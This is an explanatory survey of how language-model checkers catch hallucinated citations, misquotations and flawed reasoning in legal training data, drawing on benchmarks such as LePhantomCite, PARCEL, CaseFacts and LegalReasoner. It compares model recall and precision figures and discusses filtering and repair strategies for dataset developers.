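### LePhantomCite: how well agents catch seeded errors

Liu and colleagues also built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 entries for systems that check citations. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal courts of appeals between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting became common. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for an earlier study. The researchers checked all 300 against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

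The other 258 statements and the errors that the researchers seeded into the brief excerpts make up the benchmark's 1,107 errors, which fall into five types:

| Error | Number | How it got into the data |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | A program combined an invented reporter with random volume and page numbers |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | A program swapped in the name or the address of another real case |
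| Incorrect pincite | 177 | A program chose a page between the start of the opinion and the correct page |
| Misquotation | 167 | A model replaced one or two words with synonyms |
| Misrepresentation | 416 | A model altered the stated holding, or the error came from the earlier study |

The first two changes were made throughout a brief, so that a checker couldn't spot a false citation by comparing it with a correct copy elsewhere. To test the altered holdings, a second expert reviewed 40 of the labels and agreed with 95%.

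The researchers then ran language models as agents, which choose an action, receive the result and choose again. The agent keeps a written list of every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step it picks one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web, opening an opinion or searching inside one, and updates the list. It stops after at most 30 steps. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8 and access to CourtListener and the web. The table gives recall on the 390 test entries for four of the six systems, in percent, with precision in the last row.

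| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8 | 3.6 | 50.9 | 18.9 |
| Misquotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2 | 66.4 | 48.9 | 60.3 |
| All errors | 84.4 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Precision | 40.8 | 76.1 | 28.9 | 16.9 |

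Without the tools and the running list, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors. Its precision was slightly lower too, at 36.9%.

The perfect scores on non-existent citations come from an easy test. The seeded citations use reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", and a parser with a complete list of reporters would reject those without looking up any case. A model that invents a case usually gives it a real reporter and a plausible page. The name mismatches are more like these invented cases, and three of the four systems in the table caught at least 96% of them.

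The paper concludes that misrepresentation is the hardest error to detect, but in its results, five of the six systems scored lower on pincites than on misrepresentation. The exception, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only two points higher on pincites. Misrepresentation may well be the more harmful error, since it changes what the law appears to be.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson blame the missed pincites on a lack of access, not on the model's ability, in a blog post about an earlier version of the work (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). Access is part of the problem, since 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But when Verma put the cited page in the prompt, 14 model configurations still caught only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in citations from court opinions. GPT-5 caught 55.5%, hardly more than in LePhantomCite.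 The two tests use different documents, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better page data alone would not solve the problem. Checking that the cited page falls within the opinion's page range would not catch LePhantomCite's wrong pincites either, because every wrong page lies inside the right opinion.

Agents also waste effort on work that a script could do. GPT-5 repeated an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts and ran out of steps in 29.5%, which accounted for 36.7% of its misses. About a fifth of Claude Code's calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed at tool names. It makes more sense for a program to do every lookup once, save the results, and give the model only the court opinions that need reading.

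The agent found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made, including a citation to volume 216 of a reporter for a case in volume 276. Real briefs and opinions used as source passages can contain such errors, so their citations are worth looking up too.

### When a real case is missing from the database

The low precision would be a serious problem for a lawyer, who has to investigate every flag. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 caught 84 and wrongly flagged about 122 sound segments, while Claude Code caught 63 and wrongly flagged about 20. As with any test on seeded errors, the ratio of caught errors to false flags does not carry over to a real batch. A developer of training data can replace a doubtful example for very little money, which favours GPT-5 for its higher recall.

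The wrongly flagged citations are not a random selection. The briefs behind LePhantomCite contained 27,949 distinct citations, and a CourtListener search found no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of these had only a Westlaw or Lexis serial number, which is how lawyers usually cite decisions that no printed reporter includes. If missing citations were spread evenly, a filter that required a match for every citation would reject about 42% of correct examples with five citations each. They probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the loss smaller overall but heavier in areas of law that rely on unprinted decisions.

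Liu and colleagues left all of these citations unaltered to measure how each system treats a real case missing from the database. The test entries included 132 of them.

| System | Share of the 132 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |

A lookup that treats "not found" as "false" would flag all 132. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them by searching other sources and left 33 others pending. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it got no result from CourtListener, then found a document from another federal court that cited the case by the same number. Claude Code often searched for the opinion by its content, which can confirm that the case exists but doesn't check the Westlaw number.

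A strict filter therefore removes obscure cases and keeps famous ones, and the generating model may already favor famous cases. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* reports that older models did best on prominent cases, particularly those of the Supreme Court, and made most of their Supreme Court errors on its oldest and newest decisions. A model trained on the filtered data would see even fewer minor and recent cases than its predecessor wrote about, and the gap could widen if that model generated the next set of data. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Stanford HAI measured this effect in a training set, so its size is unknown, but the filter contributes to it by removing cases that the database lacks.

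It helps if the filter separates citations that are wrong, citations that are confirmed, and citations it can't find. If the address belongs to a different case, the reporter doesn't exist, or the quotation is not in the opinion, there is positive evidence of an error, and the developer can discard the example. If everything matches, the example moves on to the next check. If the search returns no result, the developer should search by case name and docket number (the court's own file number), then search the web, and discard the example only if both searches fail. Liu and colleagues put the price of a commercial database at up to $100 a query, so looking up every citation that is still missing would be expensive, but a small sample would show roughly how many are real.

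Coverage also differs between countries. CanLII, a free Canadian database, has judgments from every Canadian jurisdiction and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Anyone can check a citation there by hand, but Liu and colleagues' blog post notes that CanLII does not allow automated agents, so it can't be used to check thousands of examples.

Whichever database the developer uses, they should compare the courts and years of the cited cases before and after filtering. If filtering has removed many state trial court decisions or recent decisions, the developer can add new examples to replace them. It is best to generate these from the text of the obscure opinions themselves, because the developer doesn't need to look up whether an opinion exists if they have already opened it.

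## Check that the source supports the claim

Once the lookups are done, a person or a model has to read each source and compare it with the claim. Language models do this fairly well when the source contradicts the claim, but they make more mistakes when the source doesn't address the claim at all.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A checker that gives one verdict on a whole answer can approve an answer with nine true claims and one false one, so checkers usually split the answer into separate claims first. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a language model do this in four steps. The model picks out the sentences that a source could confirm, adds the context each needs to stand alone, works out how the parts of each sentence relate, and writes them out as separate claims.

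The first step matters because some text has no source. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can penalise an answer unfairly. In a legal answer, the same applies to the client's facts, which come from the question and can't be confirmed in any statute.

A claim cut out of its sentence can get the wrong verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's view of government regulations. A checker might find that he opposes regulations on AI or healthcare and call the claim false, even though that doesn't contradict the original sentence. In law, the missing context is often a condition. "The landlord owes twice the deposit" is wrong as a general rule if the original sentence began "if the landlord acted in bad faith".

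The checker then compares each claim with its source passage and chooses one of three labels. *LLMpedia* (2026) defines them strictly. A claim is supported if the evidence states it or it follows directly from the evidence. It is contradicted only if the evidence contains a statement that cannot be true together with the claim. In every other case, the evidence is insufficient, which in this setting means "not found". Here are three claims about the invented section 12-40 on rental deposits:

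| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord had 30 days to return the deposit or send a list | Supported | The section sets this deadline |
| A landlord who misses the deadline may keep the cost of repairs | Contradicted | The section lets such a landlord keep nothing |
| The landlord must pay the tenant's attorney's fees | Not found | The section does not mention fees |

A filter should discard the second claim. The third might still be right because another section could cover fees, so the developer can look for that section before discarding the claim. *LLMpedia* needed an explicit rule to keep the two labels apart. Without it, a model tends to label a claim as refuted when the evidence just doesn't mention it.

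The prompt can also list details for the checker to look for. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which concerns scientific claims, tells models to use only the supplied evidence and to watch for numbers, conditions and qualifiers. A legal version would add deadlines and words such as "may", "must" and "unless".

### Why "not found" is the hard label

A single sentence in a court opinion can support or contradict a claim, but a checker has to read the whole opinion and rule out every paraphrase to show that the claim is absent. A language model that already knows the subject can also accept a claim from memory while appearing to rely on the text.

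In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted evidence to test whether models' answers depend on it. They gave models claims with documents and asked them to label each claim and identify the sentences that supported the label. Then they deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that depends on the evidence should now answer that there isn't enough information, so its accuracy against the original labels should fall to nearly zero.

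On claims about Wikipedia articles, accuracy fell by only 55% for GPT-4o-mini and 44% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the remaining accuracy was legitimate, because a document can support a claim in more than one place. But after four rounds of deletion, Llama 3.1 8B still had about a third of its original accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had less than 2% of its own.

Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama on claims with their evidence, its accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, but the first deletion lowered it by only 11%. They trained another copy on the same data plus each claim with its evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer. This copy was about as accurate, and the first deletion lowered its accuracy by 99%.

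These were small or inexpensive models, and none of the claims were about law. Still, the deletion test costs little to run and doesn't require a lawyer. A developer can take claims that a filter has accepted, delete the supporting sentences from the source, and count how many claims still pass.

### PARCEL: claims checked against whole opinions

*When Citations Mislead?* measures the same weakness in law. Its benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about decisions that the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, issued in 2024 and 2025. Each claim imitates an explanatory parenthetical, the short note that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the case held or why it matters.

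A model wrote 849 supported claims from 85 opinions, using notes from real briefs as examples. It then altered those claims to produce about 1,700 contradicted claims and 850 not-found claims, which the opinions don't address. Some contradicted claims reverse the outcome, remove a condition or attribute the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. The not-found claims add a precedent the court never cited, a procedural detail, or an argument it never discussed.

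Seven models read the full opinion and labelled each claim.

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims passed as supported | Not-found claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.93 | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.90 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
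| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| All seven | | 4.3% | 15.4% |

Llama accounts for much of the 15.4%. Without Llama, the rate is about 10%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted claims. The models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of supported claims.

Part of Gemini 3 Flash's leading score may come from test labels that reflect the model's own judgments of what an opinion supports. The same model extracted the example notes from the briefs, and it appears to have written the test claims too, since the paper names no other generator. The paper also doesn't mention lawyers reviewing the labels.

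The hardest not-found claims were those with an added precedent, which the models labelled correctly 72% of the time on average, or about 83% excluding Llama. A program could catch many of these by searching the opinion for the precedent's name. The hardest contradicted claims were those that confused the majority with the dissent, which the models labelled correctly 86% of the time. A program can also help with these by marking where each judge's opinion begins.

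On 27 claims, at least six of the seven models failed. The paper's manual review of these failures found that models repeatedly accepted claims that were true in general but absent from the opinion. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion never uses those words and mentions only a violation of section 600 (2) (a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. Many models labelled the claim as supported, presumably because their training had covered what that section prohibits.

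A lawyer might not object to that claim, and it would probably do little harm in a training set. But a checker with this habit could also accept a well-known rule cited to a case that never adopted it. A model trained on such examples learns to attach correct rules to the wrong authorities. It is safer to add the text of section 600 to the source passage, as with a statute's definitions.

### The right case but the wrong page

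Verma used citations from real court opinions and briefs instead of generated claims. The model receives a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited case, then decides whether the case supports the point. If the citation has a pincite, the model receives only the cited pages of the case. Verma inserted errors of three grades and tested fourteen model configurations on them.

| | Court opinions | Briefs |
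|---|---|---|
| Recall, unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Recall, another case cited earlier in the document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Recall, right case but wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Sound citations wrongly flagged | 4–44% | 5–52% |

A changed page number doesn't guarantee an error, because the new page might also support the point. To check this, Verma's three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs without seeing the intended labels. Their answers matched the intended labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. All three rated seven wrong-page citations from court opinions, and they agreed with each other on six. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the seeded errors are real and that true recall is somewhat higher than the table shows.

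In one of Verma's examples of a missed error, a passage quotes a case as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context" but cites page 371 instead of page 364. Page 371 describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation. Its explanation was that the case "explicitly says" something very close to the claim, but the words it gave don't appear on the page. About two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with an invented confirmation like this, so a checker's explanation is poor evidence that it found support.

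A text search can catch many of these errors without a language model. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. The same search can test the checker if the prompt tells the model to copy out the sentence that supports the claim and a program then looks for that sentence in the source.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt. It told the model to look for any quoted words on the page, to disregard mere similarity of topic, and not to describe something as "expressly" stated unless the words were there. Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, but so did the share of sound citations flagged. These are some of the results for court opinions:

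| Model | Recall on wrong pages | Sound citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the prompt makes models more sceptical of everything instead of more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recall rose by 19 percentage points while its rate of false alarms, or sound citations wrongly flagged, rose by 25. The conclusion is too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall rose by 15 points and false alarms by only one. With the ordinary prompt, giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason raised its recall on wrong pages from 48.5% to 59.8% and reduced its false alarms from 15.6% to 13.1%.

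A smaller experiment replaced the cited opinion with a case that the opinion had criticised or distinguished (explained why it didn't apply). Every model caught at least 68% of these swaps, which is evidence against Verma's suggestion that they may be even harder to detect than wrong pages. However, each set had fewer than 40 examples.

### Why the two studies differ so much

Checking support looks nearly solved in PARCEL but unreliable in Verma's results. Much of the difference comes from what each counts as an error. In PARCEL, the model reads the whole opinion, and a claim is bad only if nothing in the opinion supports it. Verma's wrong pages come from an opinion that supports the claim on a different page, so PARCEL would count the claim as supported.

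PARCEL's not-found claims are closer to Verma's middle grade, in which the citation leads to a different case on a related subject. The fourteen configurations missed between 7% and 26% of those errors, and six of PARCEL's seven models passed between 4% and 13% of not-found claims. These ranges overlap, even though the documents and models differ. In LePhantomCite, GPT-5 missed a similar share of misrepresentations, 17%.

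The two studies still differ widely in how often their models rejected sound citations. PARCEL's models rejected 2.2% of supported claims, while Verma's rejected 4% to 52% of sound citations. PARCEL's supported claims are single statements that a model wrote directly from the opinion. A real legal paragraph may contain several points, and the checker has to work out which one the citation supports. Lawyers also cite cases by analogy, so the cited case may not state the point outright even when the citation is sound.

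PARCEL is the better guide when a developer generates claims from one opinion and checks them against it, because PARCEL's claims are similar. If a model wrote a brief and chose the citations itself, Verma's figures are more realistic.

The comparison also suggests checking in two passes. The first would compare the claim with the whole opinion, since a claim without support there is a legal error. The second would check the cited page. If only the page is wrong, the developer can search the opinion for the right one and keep the example.

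### Using several models as filters

Going by the figures in *When Citations Mislead?*, a majority vote of its seven models would have labelled 95.35% of PARCEL claims correctly, since at least four models chose a wrong label on the other 158 claims (4.65%). That is better than the average model but worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was right on about 97%. The paper still recommends combining models, for example by majority vote, because all seven were wrong on only eight claims.

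The main choice in designing a filter is how many models must accept a claim before it stays in the data. The paper reports how many models failed on each claim but not which ones, so most of the figures below are bounds calculated from its totals. PARCEL has 2,547 bad claims (contradicted or not found) and 849 good ones.

| Rule for keeping a claim | Bad claims kept | Good claims lost |
|---|---|---|
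| Gemini 3 Flash accepts it | 3.5% | Under 1% |
| At least four of seven models accept it | At most 6.2% | Under 2% |
| At least five accept it | At most 2.9% | Under 3% |
| At least six accept it | At most 1.1% | At most about 5% |
| All seven accept it | At most 0.3% | 11% to 16% |

Requiring all seven models to accept a claim removes nearly every bad claim, but it also removes at least 11% of the good ones, because Llama alone rejects that many. The loss is larger for whole answers. If a filter rejects 11% of good claims independently and discards an answer when any claim fails, it would lose about 69% of sound answers with ten claims. At 5%, it would lose about 40%. Allowing one model to dissent therefore looks better here than requiring all seven to accept, and leaving out a weak model would have a similar effect.

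*Beyond Consensus* (2025) also found that a few dissenting votes deserve more weight than a majority vote gives them. It used fourteen models to judge outputs from six others. The largest error for any of the six was 14.8% under a simple majority and 2.8% when any four judges could reject an output.

Extra models add less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one everyday sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent voters would carry the same information:

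$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

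When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. In PARCEL, at most about 1% of the claims that all seven models accepted were bad. The difference is probably because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as correct, while PARCEL's errors are clear by design. Real legal data contains both clear errors and disputed readings, so unanimous approval is probably less reliable there than in PARCEL.

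Legal knowledge tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These models answered from memory, and models probably share fewer errors when they have a source to read.

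Choosing models from different companies may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the most accurate judges it tested made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, even when they came from different companies. The most accurate majority vote among the combinations tested came from mixing these judges with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer needs a few hundred claims with trusted labels to find out which combination works and to identify the best single model, which no one could have predicted in any of these studies.

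### When the supporting case is no longer law

Comparing a claim with its source doesn't show whether a later court has overruled the source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The opinion in *Casey* supports that test, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs*, so the test no longer controls federal constitutional challenges.

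*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of 6,294 claims in everyday language about US Supreme Court cases, with a label for overruled claims. One model wrote claims from expert summaries of 3,299 cases, and a second model checked them against the summaries. The second model rejected 1,484 of 10,471 claims (14%) as unsupported, even though the first model had the summary in its prompt.

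To find overruled claims, Putta and colleagues looked for pairs of claims from different cases that contradict each other. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 25 million checks, so a program first measured how similar the claims were in meaning and kept 199,203 pairs in the range where contradictions were most common. A model found 1,946 contradictions among these and then used the dates of the cases to decide whether the later case had overruled the earlier one.

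As a final check, they required the later case to have an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded". This is weak evidence of an overruling, because those words describe what the Supreme Court did with the lower court's judgment. The Court can reverse that judgment without overruling any precedent, and it can overrule a precedent while affirming the judgment.

Human reviewers accepted 74% of the overruled claims, compared with about 90% of the others. The reviewers also checked for unclear wording, which may explain some of the rejections. An attorney who looked at 50 claims from the reviewed test set found no problems. The method can't detect when Congress has overridden a decision by statute.

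Putta and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to label 500 claims without giving it the relevant case. It labeled 60.0% correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search. They conclude that unrestricted search makes results worse, but the difference is only 13 claims. Both scores are also poor, since answering "supported" every time would have scored 56%.

Better reading alone may not solve this. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on Supreme Court cases that explicitly overrule earlier ones, and the models did worse on older cases. A citator is still the better tool if the developer can afford one. A developer without one can run the search for contradictions on the training set. Two examples that state opposite rules from cases decided decades apart are worth having a lawyer review, whether the cause is an overruling or an error.

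### Repairs that hide the error

Having a model fix an example after a filter has found a bad claim is risky, because a careless fix can remove the sign of the error but leave the error. Will (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes such a fix by a lawyer in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. A brief revised with an AI tool contained invented quotations and misstatements of law. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

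One sentence still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the claim that the personal financial interests of company fiduciaries (people such as directors, who must act in the company's interest) almost always align with the company's. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using corporate money for personal benefit and does not contain that claim. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

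The same fix would do more damage in a training set, because it defeats the simplest checks. A program can search an opinion for quoted words, but without the quotation marks it can't tell which words to search for. Similarly, deleting an invented case leaves the claim in the answer without a citation, so the answer passes the lookup, and a filter that checks only cited claims will skip the claim.

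A repair should therefore start from the claim. The developer can give the model the source passage and have it rewrite the claim to match, or delete the claim and everything that depends on it. The repaired example then has to go through every check again, including a comparison with the original to see whether it still makes the rejected claim in different words. Discarding the example and generating a new one will often take less work.

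## Check the steps of the reasoning

An answer can be a bad argument even if every claim in it is supported by its source. Correct statements of the law and the facts lead to a conclusion only if the law covers those facts. A checker that compares one claim at a time with its source doesn't check whether it does.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The invented answer about the landlord treated a late list as proof of bad faith, but it could still reach the right sum. A filter that checks only final answers keeps traces like this one.

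In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with a filter of this kind. They had DeepSeek-R1 reason through multiple-choice questions on Chinese law, and a program rejected every response whose final answer did not exactly match the answer key.

The number of flawed traces that pass such a filter depends partly on how many possible answers each question has. Suppose a model writes 100 traces. Sixty are sound and reach the right answer, and the other 40 are flawed and reach a random answer. On yes-or-no questions, 20 of the flawed traces will match the key, so a quarter of the 80 traces the filter keeps are flawed. With four options, 10 will match, or 14% of the 70 kept.

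Real errors are not random, and some are much more likely than others to pass a filter that checks only the final answer. A trace that skips a condition still reaches the right answer whenever the condition holds. If landlords in the training questions usually acted in bad faith, the filter would keep most of the traces that leave out that condition. The trained model would then skip it too, and give wrong answers when a landlord had not acted in bad faith.

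### The parts of a legal argument

Lawyers often set out an argument as a syllogism, with a general rule, the facts of the case, and a conclusion that follows from the two. When checking the argument, it helps to treat the application of the rule as a separate part, in which the writer shows that the facts meet each of the rule's conditions.

| Part | Landlord example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
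| Rule | A landlord who misses the deadline in bad faith owes twice the deposit | The statute contains this rule, with these conditions |
| Facts | The deposit was $1,500, and the list went out after 40 days | The question contains these facts |
| Application | The landlord missed the deadline and acted in bad faith | Each condition has a fact that meets it |
| Conclusion | The landlord owes $3,000 | It follows from the other three parts |

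The support checks in the previous section are enough for the rule and the facts. To check the application, a reviewer can list the rule's conditions and, next to each one, write the fact that meets it. The error in the landlord example is that no fact shows bad faith, although one shows the missed deadline. Longer arguments contain several syllogisms, because a condition such as bad faith may need its own rule for what counts as bad faith.

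### A published example that skips a condition

Bashir and colleagues print one of their level 4 items, which combines three sections of the German Civil Code. A married couple has lived apart for months, and a divorce petition is pending. A creditor seizes some property, and soon afterwards the spouse who owes the money dies. One part of the question is which date counts for calculating the couple's accrued gains. The answer, under section 1384, is the date the divorce petition became pending.

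Accrued gains are the growth in each spouse's wealth during the marriage. If one spouse gained more, that spouse owes half of the surplus to the other, according to the European e-Justice Portal. The date matters because either spouse's wealth can change between the petition and the end of the marriage.

Section 1384 is a rule for marriages that end in divorce, but this one ended in death. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with the same problem in a 1987 judgment, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces. A man petitioned for divorce in March 1982 and died that December. His widow wanted to know what he had owned in March, but his heir would disclose only what he had owned when he died. Section 1371(2), which covers death, lists the other sections that apply but omits section 1384. Two lower courts therefore held that the date of death counted.

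The Federal Court disagreed. It found that the legislature had left out section 1384 because it thought the section had no use after a spouse's death, and had overlooked deaths during divorce proceedings. The earlier date is meant to protect a spouse if the other hides or runs down assets before a divorce, and a later death doesn't remove that risk. The court therefore applied section 1384 by analogy, extending the rule to a case outside its wording because its purpose still applied.

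The analogy applies only if the divorce would have succeeded had the spouse lived. The appeal court had not examined this, so the Federal Court sent the case back. One open point was whether the couple had lived apart for three years, which would raise a presumption that the marriage had failed. The widow had given two separation dates, one of which was eight days less than three years before the death.

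A complete version of the published answer would need these steps:

1. Section 1384 sets the petition date for marriages that end in divorce.
2. This marriage ended in death, so the section does not apply directly.
3. It applies by analogy if the divorce would have succeeded.
4. This divorce would have succeeded.
5. The petition date therefore counts.

The published answer gives only the date from line 1, without its condition. That date may well be right, but the facts don't establish line 4, because the couple had been apart only for "months". Even a year's separation and a petition are not enough, according to Haufe's *Das gesetzliche Erbrecht des Ehegatten*, because the court must also find that the couple could not be expected to reconcile. A lawyer reviewing the item would also have to check whether the 1987 analogy still applies, since it concerned an older version of section 1384.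 The legislature amended that section in 2009 to bring forward the date that fixes the size of the claim, as a judgment published by Omnilex (2012) recounts.

A filter could miss this because the petition date does appear in section 1384, so the answer matches its source. The reviewer model had only the statute text behind the item, which did not include section 1371 or the judgment. As published, the item could teach a model that the petition date counts whenever there is a petition, which is wrong if the divorce would have failed. The simplest repair is to change the facts so that the spouse dies after the divorce is final, because section 1384 then applies as written. A single item can't show how common such gaps are in the rest of the data.

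### LegalReasoner: a score for every step

In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find wrong steps. They collected 58,130 Hong Kong court cases and used GPT-4 to extract the facts, the points in dispute, the court's reasoning and the judgment from each. One model reasons step by step towards a decision for or against the plaintiff, and a second model, the verifier, scores each step.

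The verifier learned from labels that combine three criteria. Correctness is whether a step fits the facts and follows proper legal logic. Progressiveness is whether it moves the argument towards a judgment. GPT-4 scored both by comparing the step with the case facts, the court's reasoning and its decision. The third criterion, potential, comes from sampling. A model completes the argument $N$ times from step $k$ onwards, and the score is the share of completions that reach the court's decision:

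$$\text{Potential}(s_k) = \frac{\text{completions that reach the court's decision}}{N}$$

The lowest of the three scores becomes the step's label, and the system flags the step as an error if that label is below 0.5. A step with 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for progressiveness and 0.3 for potential is therefore flagged, although its average is 0.67.

Potential has the same weakness as filtering by final answer. If a step wrongly assumes bad faith in a case that the plaintiff won, most completions will still favour the plaintiff, so the step will have high potential. Taking the lowest score reduces this problem, because a step that GPT-4 has marked as incorrect will score low even if its potential is high. But a sound step can also score low because its potential is low, for instance early in a difficult case where the sampling model usually makes a mistake later.

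To test the labels, Shi and colleagues annotated 160 steps by hand and compared several models' verdicts with their own. The second column below shows how often each model identified the type of error. The eight types include misapplied legal principles and conclusions that the facts don't support.

| Model | Right verdict on the step | Right type of error |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small language model | 71.2% | 65.4% |
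| Llama 3.1 70B, with a prompt | 76.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Trained verifier | 85.7% | 81.5% |

The verifier's lead over GPT-4 is three or four steps, which could be chance. Removing potential from the labels lowered the verifier's accuracy to 78.3%, a larger drop than from removing correctness (80.6%) or progressiveness (83.2%). So potential seems useful despite its weakness.

These figures don't show how many wrong steps the verifier catches, because Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the 160 were wrong. If 14% were, a verifier that approved every step would score about as well. Errors also accumulate over a trace. If each verdict independently has an 85.7% chance of being right, the verifier judges every step of a five-step trace correctly only 46% of the time.

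The paper calls its annotators legal experts but also states that all were law undergraduates. It reports no check of the step labels by practising lawyers.

Finding and correcting errors raised the whole system's agreement with the Hong Kong courts from 74.5% to 80.3%. With an ordinary prompted model as the verifier, agreement was 78.1%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the verifier's special training. In one case, a woman sues Hong Kong's metro operator after slipping in a station. The system's first draft makes the operator liable regardless of fault. The system then looks up the relevant ordinance, which requires only reasonable care, corrects the step and rejects the claim. That error changed the outcome, so a comparison with the court's decision could also have caught it. Agreement with the courts doesn't show whether the verifier also finds errors that leave the outcome unchanged.

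A developer can test the verifier by taking traces that a lawyer has approved, removing one condition from each, and counting how many of the damaged steps the verifier flags.

### LexReward: rubrics for reasoning

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) grades the argument as a whole. Legal experts helped choose its criteria for style, content and the chain of reasoning. The four criteria for reasoning are that the steps are well ordered, complete, correct, and free of repetition or conflict.

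For tasks that prescribe a sequence of steps, a program scores the reasoning. It checks "correctness" by testing whether each step has the right function, such as identifying the statute, which is much weaker than checking whether the statute applies. For other tasks, an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lists the defects and where they occur. Under its prompt, an inference is defective if no facts or legal grounds in the source support it. That test should catch the inference from a late list to bad faith, provided the judge notices that the two are separate conditions.

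Rubric scores often tie, so Cai, Dai and colleagues also used them to train reward models, which give an answer a continuous score. Five small models answered each question, the rubric scored the answers, and the higher- and lower-scoring ones became preference pairs. The training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the question, $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 2 points for the better answer, for example, means the model gives an 88% probability that it is better.

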